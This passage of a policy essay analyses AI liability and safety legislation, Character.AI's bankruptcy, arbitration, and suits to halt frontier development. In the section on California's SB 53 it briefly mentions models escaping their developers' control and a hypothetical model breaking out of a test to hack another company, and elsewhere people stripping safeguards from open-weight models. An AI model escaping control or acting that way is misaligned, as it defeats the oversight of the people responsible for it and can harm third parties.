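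The bill covers more companies than the Future of Life Institute's own summary, *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026), suggests. According to the summary, liability falls only on frontier developers, who train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and not on startups. But both the summary and the bill make distributors and deployers jointly liable. The bill defines deployers to include anyone who integrates a frontier model into a product, as many startups do. Under joint and several liability, Lena could collect the full amount from any one of the responsible companies, which would then have to recover the others' shares itself.

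A company below the 10²⁶ figure can also count as a frontier developer if it develops, maintains or controls a frontier model, which the bill defines by what the model can do. A model qualifies if it can handle at least two kinds of mental task, such as language and reasoning, and could cause serious harm, including severe psychological harm, without meaningful human control. A fairly small companion chatbot might meet that definition.

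### Why the catastrophe bill doesn't help Lena

The institute's other bill does away with the need to prove a defect, but only for disasters. Under the Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), developing and releasing a frontier model would count as an abnormally dangerous activity, the category that courts already use for blasting. Someone who blasts rock pays for the neighbor's cracked walls however carefully they placed the charge. A frontier developer would similarly pay for catastrophic harm, defined as any of the following:

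- at least 100 deaths;
- substantial physical injury or illness to at least 500 people;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure;
- more than $1 billion in property damage within 12 months.

Lena's injury is terrible, but the bill doesn't apply to a single injury. The deaths or injuries don't have to come from one event, though, so a claimant can add up the harm that one developer's models caused over any 12 months. If the same company's chatbots had substantially injured 499 other people in that period, Lena might qualify, but someone would have to prove what caused each injury. The coordinated California proceeding against OpenAI included only about two dozen suits in July.

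The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) argues for dropping the defect requirement mainly on the grounds that victims can't get evidence of a defect from inside developers' labs. That is a good reason not to make victims prove carelessness. But the hardest question after a disaster may be whether the model caused it. If a terrorist used a chatbot's help to make a weapon, the developer could argue that the terrorist's crime broke the chain of causation. The bill rules out the defense that a model acted autonomously, but it has no clause on criminal misuse.

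Under the bill, victims could sue individually or as a class within six years of discovering the injury. The state attorney general could also seek up to $5 million per violation, with no cap for attacks on infrastructure or other serious disruptions to it. Only frontier developers would pay, because the bill exempts independent deployers, cloud providers, users and universities. Contracts that shift the cost to smaller firms would be void.

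The bill also has a special rule for open-weight models. Anyone who downloads a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, can run or modify the model. For five years after releasing weights, a developer would be strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any use of them or from any model derived from them.

| Rule | What the claimant must show | Main defenses left | Who may sue | Who pays |
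| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary negligence | Duty, carelessness and causation | Reasonable care, unforeseeable harm, another cause | Anyone to whom the company owed a duty | Whoever was careless |
| AI LEAD Act | Careless design or warning, a broken promise or a defect, plus causation | No safer design, an obvious danger, someone else's substantial modification, another cause | Injured people, classes, state and US attorneys general | Usually the developer, sometimes the deployer |
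| New Jersey A5607 | Injury to a user, caused by using the chatbot | Another cause, and perhaps the lack of a defect | Injured users, with the attorney general enforcing the bill's other rules | Any provider, including a distributor |
| Institute's product bill | A defect, judged partly by testing, plus causation | No defect, unforeseeable alteration by someone else, another cause | Anyone who can sue under the state's product law | Developers, distributors and deployers that helped to cause the harm |
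| Institute's catastrophe bill | Catastrophic harm caused by a frontier model | Harm below the thresholds, another cause | People who suffer the harm, the state attorney general | Frontier developers only |

### Bills that protect companies in return for something

The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025), or RISE Act, is a bill that Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025. It would protect developers from suits over their models' errors when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses the AI to serve a client. To qualify, a developer would first have to publish a model card covering training data, testing and limitations, and a specification that includes the hidden instructions and other guidance that shape the model's behavior. The developer would also have to tell professionals how the product is known to fail.

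A developer has 30 days to update these documents after it releases a new version or discovers a serious new failure. If it misses the deadline, it loses protection from claims over later harm that the omission causes. The act never protects recklessness or willful misconduct.

Lena was using the chatbot by herself, so its developer would get no protection. If her therapist had instead used it during a session and followed its bad advice, and the developer had published the required documents, she could sue the therapist for ordinary carelessness but could not sue the developer for it. The therapist would at least have had a chance to read the warnings. But the developer gets its immunity by disclosing its testing, even if that testing was inadequate. A developer could truthfully state in its model card that it had tested only single messages and still qualify, unless a court thought that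 releasing the chatbot was reckless.

The Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis' *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025) quotes her as saying, correctly, that the bill "doesn't create blanket immunity for AI". She wants licensed professionals to remain responsible for the advice they give. VentureBeat's *Senators RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* expected industry to press for broader rights to redact the published documents. According to PolicySoup's *S. 2081*, the bill was still in the Senate Commerce Committee. Like the AI LEAD Act, it will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first.

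California's SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney first proposed it, offered much broader protection. The attorney general would approve private organizations to certify AI models and applications. If a certified product injured someone, certification would be a complete defense unless the defendant had acted intentionally. If such an organization had certified Lena's chatbot, she would have lost even with proof that the company had been careless.

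The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) severely criticized this. It argued that a certified company would have little reason to keep looking for new dangers, and that deployers would have a reason not to look, since knowing about a danger might make later harm seem intentional. It also warned that certifiers competing for business might lower their standards. Fathom, the group sponsoring the bill, hoped to become one of the certifiers. Business groups also opposed the bill, partly because they thought its standards were unclear and left industry out.

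McNerney then agreed to replace the immunity with a rebuttable presumption of due care, so a court would assume a certified developer had been careful until it saw evidence to the contrary. This would give the developer little extra protection, because a plaintiff in a negligence case already has to prove carelessness. Lena would need the same evidence about untested long conversations with or without the presumption. The presumption wouldn't matter in a strict liability claim, which doesn't depend on whether the company was careful.

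Legislators later changed the bill a great deal. By January 2026, BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 813* listed its title as independent verification organizations. The final version creates a state framework for designating outside groups to assess AI safety, according to ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*. It became law on September 9, 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813*. Whether the law gives an assessed company any advantage in court depends on the wording of the enacted statute, Chapter 179. Even without a special rule, a good assessment could be useful evidence of reasonable care, as California's trial lawyers argued when they opposed the immunity in the original bill.

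An Illinois bill would limit developers' liability for the same sort of disaster that the Future of Life Institute wants them to pay for. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a frontier developer wouldn't be liable for "critical harms" if it hadn't caused them intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. These harms include the death or serious injury of at least 100 people and $1 billion in property damage, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). A careless company that had published both documents could therefore avoid paying for a hundred deaths but still be liable for Lena's injury, which falls below the threshold. This seems hard to justify unless the fear of ruinous damages would keep useful models off the market.

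### Is it fair to make companies pay for replies they can't predict?

NetChoice (2026), a technology trade association, made the main case against strict liability in its testimony on the Illinois chatbot bill. It argued that a chatbot's maker can't foresee every failure because the chatbot changes with updates and its replies depend on what the user types, whereas a brake pad stays the same after it leaves the factory and fails in predictable ways. NetChoice also argued that negligence and fraud law already punish companies that behave badly, and that liability without fault would discourage companies from offering useful products.

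To be liable in tort, a company usually must have been able to foresee the kind of harm, but not every detail. The general failure in Lena's case was foreseeable because OpenAI had publicly acknowledged that safeguards can weaken in long conversations, even though nobody could have predicted the exact sentence her chatbot wrote. The AI LEAD Act also limits its strict liability ground to reasonably foreseeable use and misuse.

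The objection is stronger when nobody had seen the failure before. Supporters of strict liability can answer that a company that chooses to sell an unpredictable product should pay for the unexpected harm it causes, since the company earns the revenue and can buy insurance. I find this answer persuasive only where the claimant must show that something was wrong with the product.

The People-First clause has no explicit requirement of that kind. Suppose a chatbot gives a correct recipe for fried chicken and the cook burns a hand on the pan. The injury came, at least loosely, through the use of the chatbot, and the company would escape liability only if a judge read "caused" narrowly. NetChoice is right that the Illinois bill, which uses nearly the same words, should define this better. NetChoice also warns that the definition of a chatbot could cover search results or a GPS device's spoken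 directions, though a court might well decide that those don't simulate conversation.

### Small firms and open-weight developers

The People-First bill has no size threshold. It covers any person "creating, distributing, or otherwise making available a chatbot", so a tutoring startup or a hardware store with a customer-service assistant would face the same rule as OpenAI, although the startup and the store can do little to fix the underlying model. The drafters say they covered all chatbots because chatbots can do devastating harm to people of all ages. One argument for including small companies is that an injured child needs compensation whoever ran the app. A legislature could keep that protection and reduce the burden on small deployers by letting them recover the compensation they pay from the model's developer.

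The AI LEAD Act does roughly this, but it works badly if American courts can't reach the developer. For example, a small American app might run on a free model from a Chinese lab. The bill requires foreign developers to name an agent in the United States before offering their systems there, which would make them easier to sue. If the lab ignored the rule and the court had no jurisdiction over it, the app company would owe everything the lab would have owed. Small firms would then have a reason to prefer models from developers that could pay damages, even when a free model worked equally well.

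Developers of open-weight models can't recall a model once people have downloaded it, and they may never know if someone fine-tunes it to remove its safeguards. Under the AI LEAD Act, the developer isn't strictly liable for harm caused solely by a substantial modification. The institute's product bill is harsher, because a change doesn't count as a substantial alteration if the developer knew or should have known that the release would make it possible. Since people are known to strip safeguards from open models, the original developer would often remain liable.

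More caution is reasonable before a release that nobody can reverse. But five years is a long time to be responsible for strangers' modifications, and some developers might stop publishing weights, which researchers and small businesses use. The catastrophe bill limits this burden by covering only developers that have used more than 10²⁶ operations in a training run, and only foreseeable disasters, while the product bill has neither limit.

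### Does strict liability deter more than negligence?

In the standard economic analysis of accidents, negligence and strict liability often lead companies to take the same amount of care. Suppose that testing long conversations would cost Lena's company $3 million and prevent $10 million of injuries. If courts judge negligence accurately, the company will run the tests under either rule, because paying for the injuries would cost more. If a further round of testing would cost $15 million and prevent only $5 million of injuries, the company won't run it under either rule. Strict liability would make the company pay for those injuries, while negligence would leave the loss with the victims.

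Strict liability deters more than negligence when carelessness is hard to prove. If victims could prove carelessness in only one case in five, the company would expect to pay $2 million for skipping the first round of tests, which is less than the tests cost. Under strict liability, it would expect to pay the full $10 million if victims could always prove causation, but only $2 million if they could prove it in one case in five. For injuries like Lena's, where causation is the main dispute, the gain in deterrence could be small. It would probably be larger for injuries such as those from a wrong dose of medicine, where the link between the answer and the injury is easier to trace.

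Neither rule can make a company pay more than it has. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) explains that no firm could cover the full damage from a large enough catastrophe, so the threat of liability stops growing long before the potential harm does. This weakens the institute's catastrophe bill in the cases it is meant for. Ramakrishnan (2026) argues that governments or neutral experts must also check developers' work in advance.

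## Whether the threat of lawsuits changes the decision to launch

Liability law affects a company's decision to launch a chatbot only through what the company expects to pay later for harm the chatbot causes. A rule that favors injured people will have little effect on that decision if the company expects that most of them will never sue, or that it will be bankrupt by the time they do.

### When lawsuits work better than safety rules

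The economist Steven Shavell compared lawsuits after harm with safety rules enforced beforehand in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). He argued that the choice depends on four conditions:

- Liability has the advantage if firms know more than regulators about the dangers of their products and the cost of reducing them. AI developers usually do know more about their own models. But a regulator that received incident reports from every company might notice a pattern that no single company could see.
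- Regulation has the advantage if firms couldn't pay for the harm they might cause. Google can easily pay for one person's injury. A small companion app may not be able to, and no company could pay for a pandemic that its model helped someone start.
- Regulation also has the advantage if firms are likely to escape being sued, because the harm is spread thinly, appears years later or is hard to trace. Saved conversations make some chatbot injuries easier to trace than, say, illness from polluted air.
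- Liability is usually cheaper to run, because courts get involved only after harm, while a regulator has to supervise safe firms too. That matters for the thousands of businesses that put a chatbot on their website. It matters much less for the handful of companies that train frontier models.

Shavell concluded that society should often use both liability and regulation. For AI, his conditions favor liability when a large company's chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of medicine to one customer, because the company can pay and the advice is on record. They favor regulation for catastrophes and for companies with little money. Suicide and self-harm cases fall in between, since a large company could pay, but families may seldom be able to prove that the chatbot caused the harm.

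### An invented example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that three more months of testing would cost a firm $30 million and cut the expected number of serious injuries from ten to four. Each injury costs $10 million.

| The firm's situation | Expected claims without the tests | Expected claims with the tests | Saving | Worth $30 million? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It pays for every injury | $100 million | $40 million | $60 million | Yes |
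| It has a 30% chance of paying for each injury | $30 million | $12 million | $18 million | No |
| It pays for every injury but has only $20 million | $20 million | $20 million | Nothing | No |

In all three rows, the tests prevent $60 million of harm for $30 million, so they are equally valuable to the public. In the second row, the firm skips them because it expects the victims to bear most of the loss. It would need at least a 50% chance of having to pay for the harm before the tests were worth the money. In the third row, four injuries would bankrupt the firm, as would ten, so it has no financial reason to prevent the other six.

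Whether a firm launches at all can depend on the same numbers. Suppose the first firm expects to earn $50 million from the chatbot before paying for tests or claims. If it were certain to pay claims, it wouldn't launch, because its costs would be $70 million even with the tests. With a 30% chance of paying, it would make $8 million with the tests and $20 million without them, so it would launch without testing.

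Shavell called the problem in the third row the "judgment-proof" problem in a 1986 article of that name, and found it less severe under negligence than under strict liability. Suppose a firm has $60 million. Under strict liability, it would lose everything to claims if it skipped the tests. If it ran them, it would spend $30 million on testing and lose the rest to claims, so it would be no better off. Under negligence, a court might decide that the tests amounted to reasonable care. The firm would then owe nothing for the remaining injuries and keep $30 million, so it would have a good reason to test. Strict liability has an advantage when carelessness is hard to prove, but that advantage can therefore disappear if the firm is short of money. The firm with $20 million couldn't afford the tests under either rule.

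Real executives also worry about their reputations, and some would test because they don't want to hurt anyone. But the example probably overstates deterrence because it ignores delay. A court may take years to decide a claim, and by then the executives who chose the launch date may have left.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating while a court supervises what happens to its debts and property. The company estimated its assets and its liabilities at between $50 million and $100 million each, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Character.AI files for bankruptcy, to sell some assets to Disney* (2026).

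Disney made an opening bid of $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive license to some of the company's technology. The company explained in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) that it planned to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims. In such a sale, people with claims against the old company are generally paid from the proceeds and can't pursue the buyer. The buyer in an ordinary purchase of a whole company usually takes on its lawsuits.

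According to Park (2026), in *Disney Wants Character.AI's Tech Without Its Lawsuits*, Wired reported that Disney had asked Character.AI to go bankrupt so that Disney could get its technology without the lawsuits. The court notice mentions a transition services agreement between the two companies, dated September 18, more than three weeks before the filing. They were therefore preparing a deal before the bankruptcy, but the date doesn't show who proposed the bankruptcy or why.

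A company called Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the app, the brand and the AI models at auction with a bid worth more than $32 million. The cash part is $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney won its license for the original $20 million. Judge Brendan Shannon is due to consider both sales on December 7 and 8. If he approves them, Character.ai expects to complete them around the end of the month, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026).

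The two sales would bring in $44.7 million in cash, which is less than the lowest estimate of the company's liabilities and less than half the highest. The company may have other assets, and the buyer may take over some debts. But the lawyers and bankers who run a bankruptcy are paid before ordinary creditors, who normally include people with injury claims.

Many of the families had already settled. In January 2026, the parties to a Texas suit told the court that their settlement would probably resolve similar cases (Mealey's, *Parties Seek Stay After Possible Settlement Of AI Chatbot Suit*, 2026). The court dismissed Megan Garcia's Florida case in October (Jones, *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, 2026). The settlement terms are private, so outsiders can't tell how much the families received or whether the company still owed them anything when it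 filed for bankruptcy.

If an AI company files for bankruptcy, people who haven't settled with it are in a worse position than those who have, because the filing pauses most private suits against the company. When the AI voice company Lovo filed in 2026, a judge paused a case that voice actors had brought against it. Lovo estimated its assets at $245,224, according to Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors’ Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm’s Bankruptcy* (2026), so the actors might have collected little even if they had won. States can usually continue suits to enforce consumer-protection laws, the kind Kentucky brought against Character.AI, but they can't collect damages outside the bankruptcy case.

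Despite the buyers' protection, Smirks and Pangs will be responsible for harm that the app does under its management, and some older claims may survive too. General Motors sold its business to a new company in its 2009 bankruptcy. A federal appeals court later let owners of cars with faulty ignition switches sue the new company, because the old one had known about the fault and hadn't given them proper notice of the sale. A teenager who doesn't yet know that Character.AI harmed them might make a similar argument.

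Character.AI might well have failed without a single lawsuit, because it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. At that rate, it would lose more than $20 million between the bankruptcy filing and the planned sale. In a court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company blamed its high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, mainly emphasizes the company's losses.

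The bankruptcy is evidence of what happens to claims after a company runs out of money. Injured people must compete with other creditors for a limited sum, while a much richer company can buy the useful technology at auction. The bankruptcy is almost no help in explaining why Character.AI launched when it did. Nobody outside the company knows whether its founders considered lawsuits, or whether they skipped tests because they expected to be unable to pay.

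The company had also been worth far more before it was sued. In August 2024, Google licensed its technology and rehired its founders in a deal that the Wall Street Journal put at about $2.7 billion, much of which went to shareholders. Garcia sued two months later. The people who had profited most from the launch therefore had little left to lose in the bankruptcy, although Garcia did sue the founders personally. She also sued Google, which probably mattered a lot because Google could afford a settlement that Character.AI could not.

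### Making companies carry more of the cost

One proposed remedy is for states to require any company that launches a chatbot to carry enough liability insurance to pay for the injuries it might cause, as they do with drivers. In the invented example, where the firm has $20 million, an insurer would need to charge it at least $100 million without the extra tests and $40 million with them. The lower premium would give the firm a reason to test. If it couldn't persuade investors to fund the tests and the premium, it wouldn't launch.

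This works only if the insurer can tell good tests from bad ones. If it charges everyone the same premium, the firm again saves nothing by testing, and a richer firm that used to fear losing its own money may become less careful. Insurers also have little past data for estimating chatbot injuries, and one faulty update could injure customers everywhere at once. In 2025, the Financial Times reported that several large insurers had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from business policies. If insurance is compulsory and insurers refuse to sell it, firms cannot legally launch.

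Higher damages could make up for the claims that companies escape. If a firm pays for only 30% of the injuries it causes, a court could make it pay three and a third times the harm in each case it loses. Testing would then save the firm the full $60 million. But this can't help with a catastrophe, because nobody could collect the money, and there might be no survivors to sue.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed that courts award punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, when an AI system causes a small harm that could easily have been a disaster. Suppose a model causes a $10 million accident, and the evidence shows that releasing it created a one-in-10,000 chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, for an expected cost of $100 million. If releasing the model was certain to cause the accident,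 the court would add $100 million to the compensation. If the accident had only a 50% chance of happening, the court would add $200 million, because the company would expect to pay only half the time. Either way, the company would expect to pay $100 million in punitive damages even if the catastrophe never happened, so it would have to take that risk into account before launching.

A court would have no reliable way to estimate the one-in-10,000 chance. If the real chance were one in a million, the right amount would be $1 million instead of $100 million. Most states also reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, a requirement that Weil would remove. Even if legislatures agreed, both punitive awards in this example would be at least ten times the compensation, and the Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that the Constitution will rarely allow that. The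 proposal also depends on a smaller accident happening before a catastrophe, and there may not be one.

A third idea is to make investors or parent companies pay when a firm can't. Shareholders normally lose only what they invested, so they can profit from a risky launch and leave victims with the remaining losses. In 1991, the law professors Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman proposed making each shareholder liable for a share of the company's unpaid injury claims in proportion to their holding. A large investor would then have a reason to ask about testing before funding a launch. The usual objection is that a person who owns a few shares can't supervise the company, and that rich investors would sell their shares to people courts can't easily collect from.

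The Future of Life Institute's catastrophe bill would instead make all the frontier developers in a model's chain of development jointly and severally liable. If a startup caused a disaster by retraining another company's frontier model, and both counted as frontier developers, the victims could collect the full damages from the richer company.

Suppliers may stop selling to an industry if they could end up paying for a bankrupt customer's product. In 1990, Vitek, which made jaw implants that often failed, went bankrupt, and patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a few cents' worth of Teflon for each implant. DuPont won nearly all of the cases but spent millions defending them. It then stopped supplying makers of permanent implants, as did other suppliers. The economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found that innovation in implants, measured by patents, fell sharply afterwards. This suggests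 that the fear of lawsuits can strongly affect business decisions, even when a company expects to win. If Google and OpenAI feared paying for harm caused by companion apps built on their models, they might refuse to supply the apps' developers. That could protect children from carelessly designed apps, but it could equally cut off a well-designed one that helps lonely adults.

Another possible penalty is the destruction of a company's model, which can be imposed even if the company has no cash. Forty-one states and the District of Columbia oppose the sale of Character.AI users' data, according to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. State attorneys general asked the judge to exclude certain sensitive data from the sale, along with the models trained on it. Character.AI says it won't transfer the accounts or data of users under 18, but deleting a conversation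 doesn't necessarily remove what a model learned from it. Jones points to a 2022 case in which WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, had to destroy any models built with data collected from children under 13 through its Kurbo program. A firm that expected to lose its model might train it more carefully. In a bankruptcy, however, the model may be the most valuable thing left to sell, so destroying it would leave less money for the people the company had injured.

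### Arbitration

A company can also reduce its expected payments by keeping claims out of court. Many websites' terms of service require users to take any dispute to a private arbitrator, who decides without a jury and usually without publicity, so other injured people may never hear about the case. Courts rarely overturn the arbitrator's decision, and the terms often forbid class actions. In most states minors can cancel many of their contracts, but their families may still have to argue about whether a court or an arbitrator should decide if the arbitration clause applies.

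This happened to one of the two families in the Texas suit against Character.AI. By October 2025 their case was on hold, and they had to take an arbitrator's partial award back to the judge and ask to continue, according to Mealey's *Family Cites Arbitration Win In Bid To Lift Stay* (2025). The settlement came about three months later.

On November 16, 2026, Senators Hawley and Durbin introduced a bill under which arbitration agreements signed before a dispute would not apply when a minor is harmed online. *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026) describes a hearing they held the next day on Roblox, a gaming platform that Hawley accused of forcing abused children into arbitration. Law professor Myriam Gilles testified that a 2022 law already bans forced arbitration of sexual assault claims, but that Roblox argues it covers only completed physical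 assaults and doesn't apply to platforms. She also warned that a new right to sue achieves little if the suits end in private.

Roblox objected that its legal position on arbitration doesn't measure how safe its platform is. That is true, but the bill is about whether families can go to court, and arbitration benefits an unsafe company as much as a safe one. A better objection is that arbitration can be faster and cheaper than a trial and can spare a child from testifying in public. The bill targets only agreements made before a dispute, so it would address this objection if it let families choose arbitration afterward. The bill wouldn't help adults, and it would make little difference to a company like Character.AI once the company ran out of money. Durbin is retiring in January, when the bill will lapse unless Congress passes it first.

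### Asking a court to stop the launch

Under all of these fixes, someone still has to be injured first. On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits tried to avoid this by asking a court in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced AI models. They sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division under California's laws against unfair business practices. Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) that the nonprofits cite warnings from the companies' own leaders that the technology could threaten humanity.

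Courts can order someone to stop a dangerous activity before it hurts anyone. In *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981), the Illinois Supreme Court ordered the owner of a hazardous-waste site to close it and remove the waste, although the state had licensed the site and the feared disaster hadn't happened. After experts testified about the particular chemicals buried there and the old coal mine underneath, the court found serious harm highly probable.

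The nonprofits will find it much harder to show that. An executive who says AI could end humanity hasn't admitted that the company's next model probably will. The companies can also say they issued the warnings because they take safety seriously, and that they adopted their safeguards in response to the danger. Still, the statements are more useful than anything an outside critic could say, since the companies can't easily dismiss their own chief executives as alarmists.

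The nonprofits must also show that they are entitled to sue. Since 2004, a private plaintiff under California's main unfair-competition statute has had to show that it lost money or property because of the unfair practice, so worrying about extinction isn't enough. In 2023, the California Supreme Court made this easier for organizations by deciding that a doctors' association could count the staff time it had spent responding to an insurer's policy as a loss. Public Citizen might point to money it has spent dealing with the effects of AI, excluding money spent on the lawsuit. The state's attorney general could bring the same claim without having lost anything.

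If the case were in federal court, the nonprofits would need to show a concrete and imminent injury. Two men failed to do this when they sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, which they feared would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. A federal appeals court ruled against them in 2010, partly because their fear was speculative. Far more experts believe that advanced AI is dangerous than ever believed the collider was, but the nonprofits would still have to connect that danger to particular models that these five companies are building.

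A judge who accepted all of this might still hesitate to order the halt to frontier development that the nonprofits want. California courts sometimes refuse to use the unfair-competition law to settle complicated questions of economic policy, which they think legislators or regulators should decide. To order a halt, the judge would also have to define a frontier model, decide which research could continue and determine when the rest would be safe enough to restart. A court could much more easily issue and supervise a narrower order, such as one stopping a single company from releasing a model until it had finished a test it had publicly promised.

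## Legal duties to test a model before release

A legislature can decide in advance what developers must test and who may release a model once the results are in, whereas a judge asked to stop a launch has to work out what a safe model would look like. California and New York let the developer decide whether to release a model if it publishes some information about its tests. Other bills would make the developer meet a legal standard, bring in an outside auditor, or send the model to a government laboratory.

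An invented case helps to compare them. A week before launch, a large developer's testers find that its new model can help an amateur make a dangerous virus. Filters stop all but one in fifty requests for this help.

### Publish the tests, then release

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the law, which covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. The main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

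A large developer must publish and follow a framework describing how it decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, and how it uses outside testers. For each new or substantially modified model, it must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. It can publish this summary at the same time as it releases the model.

SB 53 does not require specific tests or set a passing score. The developer in the virus case would have to summarize its testers' findings, although it could redact details to protect public safety. It could then release the model unless its own framework prohibited that. If it released the model anyway, the state attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for a company large enough to be covered.

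SB 53 makes a company's safety promises enforceable, but only until the company changes them. A developer that changes its safety framework has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. The law was already in force when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training, and did not prevent the change.

The law also covers a narrow set of dangers. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. If 60 teenagers harmed themselves after 60 separate conversations, the law wouldn't treat that as a single incident. A developer can comply with SB 53 without testing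 how its model answers a suicidal user.

Earlier versions of SB 53 would have required more of developers. In July 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) proposed yearly outside audits, starting in 2030 to give the small auditing industry time to grow. The version it analyzed would also have required developers to explain their reasoning if they released a model that posed a catastrophic risk. Neither requirement is in the final law. According to the California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the September amendments that removed the audits also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million. Instead of publishing their assessments of the risks from using models internally, developers must give confidential summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

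Another amendment limited which accidents developers must report, so that losing control of a model now counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. If a model broke out of a test and hacked another company without injuring anyone, its developer would often have no duty to report it to California.

New York's RAISE Act ended up similar to California's SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) says she had reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its entire text with California's. The compromise took much of its wording from SB 53. Hochul signed the amendments in March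 2026, and they take effect on January 1, 2027.

The amended text from the New York State Senate is stricter than California's law in a few ways. Developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days, and repeat violations can bring penalties of up to $3 million each. Large developers must also file a statement of who owns them, and pay a share of the regulator's costs, before they develop or deploy a frontier model in the state. The act doesn't prohibit developers from releasing a model that did badly in a test, and it doesn't let injured people sue under it.

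### Release only if the risk is reasonable

Legislators in both states had first passed much stronger bills. California's 2024 bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to adopt a safety protocol before training a frontier model and to be able to shut the model down. According to the Assembly committee, developers would also have had to assess the model's risks and put reasonable safeguards in place before release, subject to outside audits. The bill would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm and created a state Board of Frontier Models to oversee developers.

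Under this rule, the developer in the virus case would have to decide whether its filters were good enough. They probably aren't, because if each attempt has an independent one-in-fifty chance of success, someone who tries 100 times has an 87% chance of getting the help at least once. The developer would first judge whether that was reasonable, but the attorney general could challenge its judgment in court.

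Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047. He agreed that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe, but wrote that the bill was "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He also objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous, and that it applied regardless of whether anyone was using a model in a risky setting. Both are fair criticisms of any rule based on computing power, but SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, also relies on a computing threshold and adds a revenue threshold.

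The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the version of RAISE that the legislature first passed, similarly barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if that would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". It defined this as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Developers had to record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. The attorney general could ask a court for an order enforcing these duties, or for penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. An earlier Senate draft also required yearly independent audits, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill.

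IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk* reported industry groups' arguments that developers can't foresee every harm and that companies would stop offering advanced models in New York. The first argument doesn't fit the bill's text very well, because the ban covered only unreasonable risks. Harm from a person's misuse of a model counted only if the misuse was reasonably foreseeable and the developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced it. Hochul's complaint is stronger. A developer wouldn't know before launch whether a court would consider a one-in-fifty failure rate reasonable, because no court had decided such a case.

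### Outside auditors and an emergency brake

Two federal proposals would have independent experts check the developer's judgment. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). They invited comments before formally introducing it, according to the Office of Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026). Under the draft, a large developer would hire a federally licensed verifier every six months to check its compliance and judge whether its safeguards were adequate, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). The draft also included a federal program for testing models, but participation would be voluntary.

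Seven weeks later, Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act* (FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925; U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It divides developers into three tiers, and those in the higher tiers must also meet the requirements of the lower ones.

| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
| --- | --- | --- |
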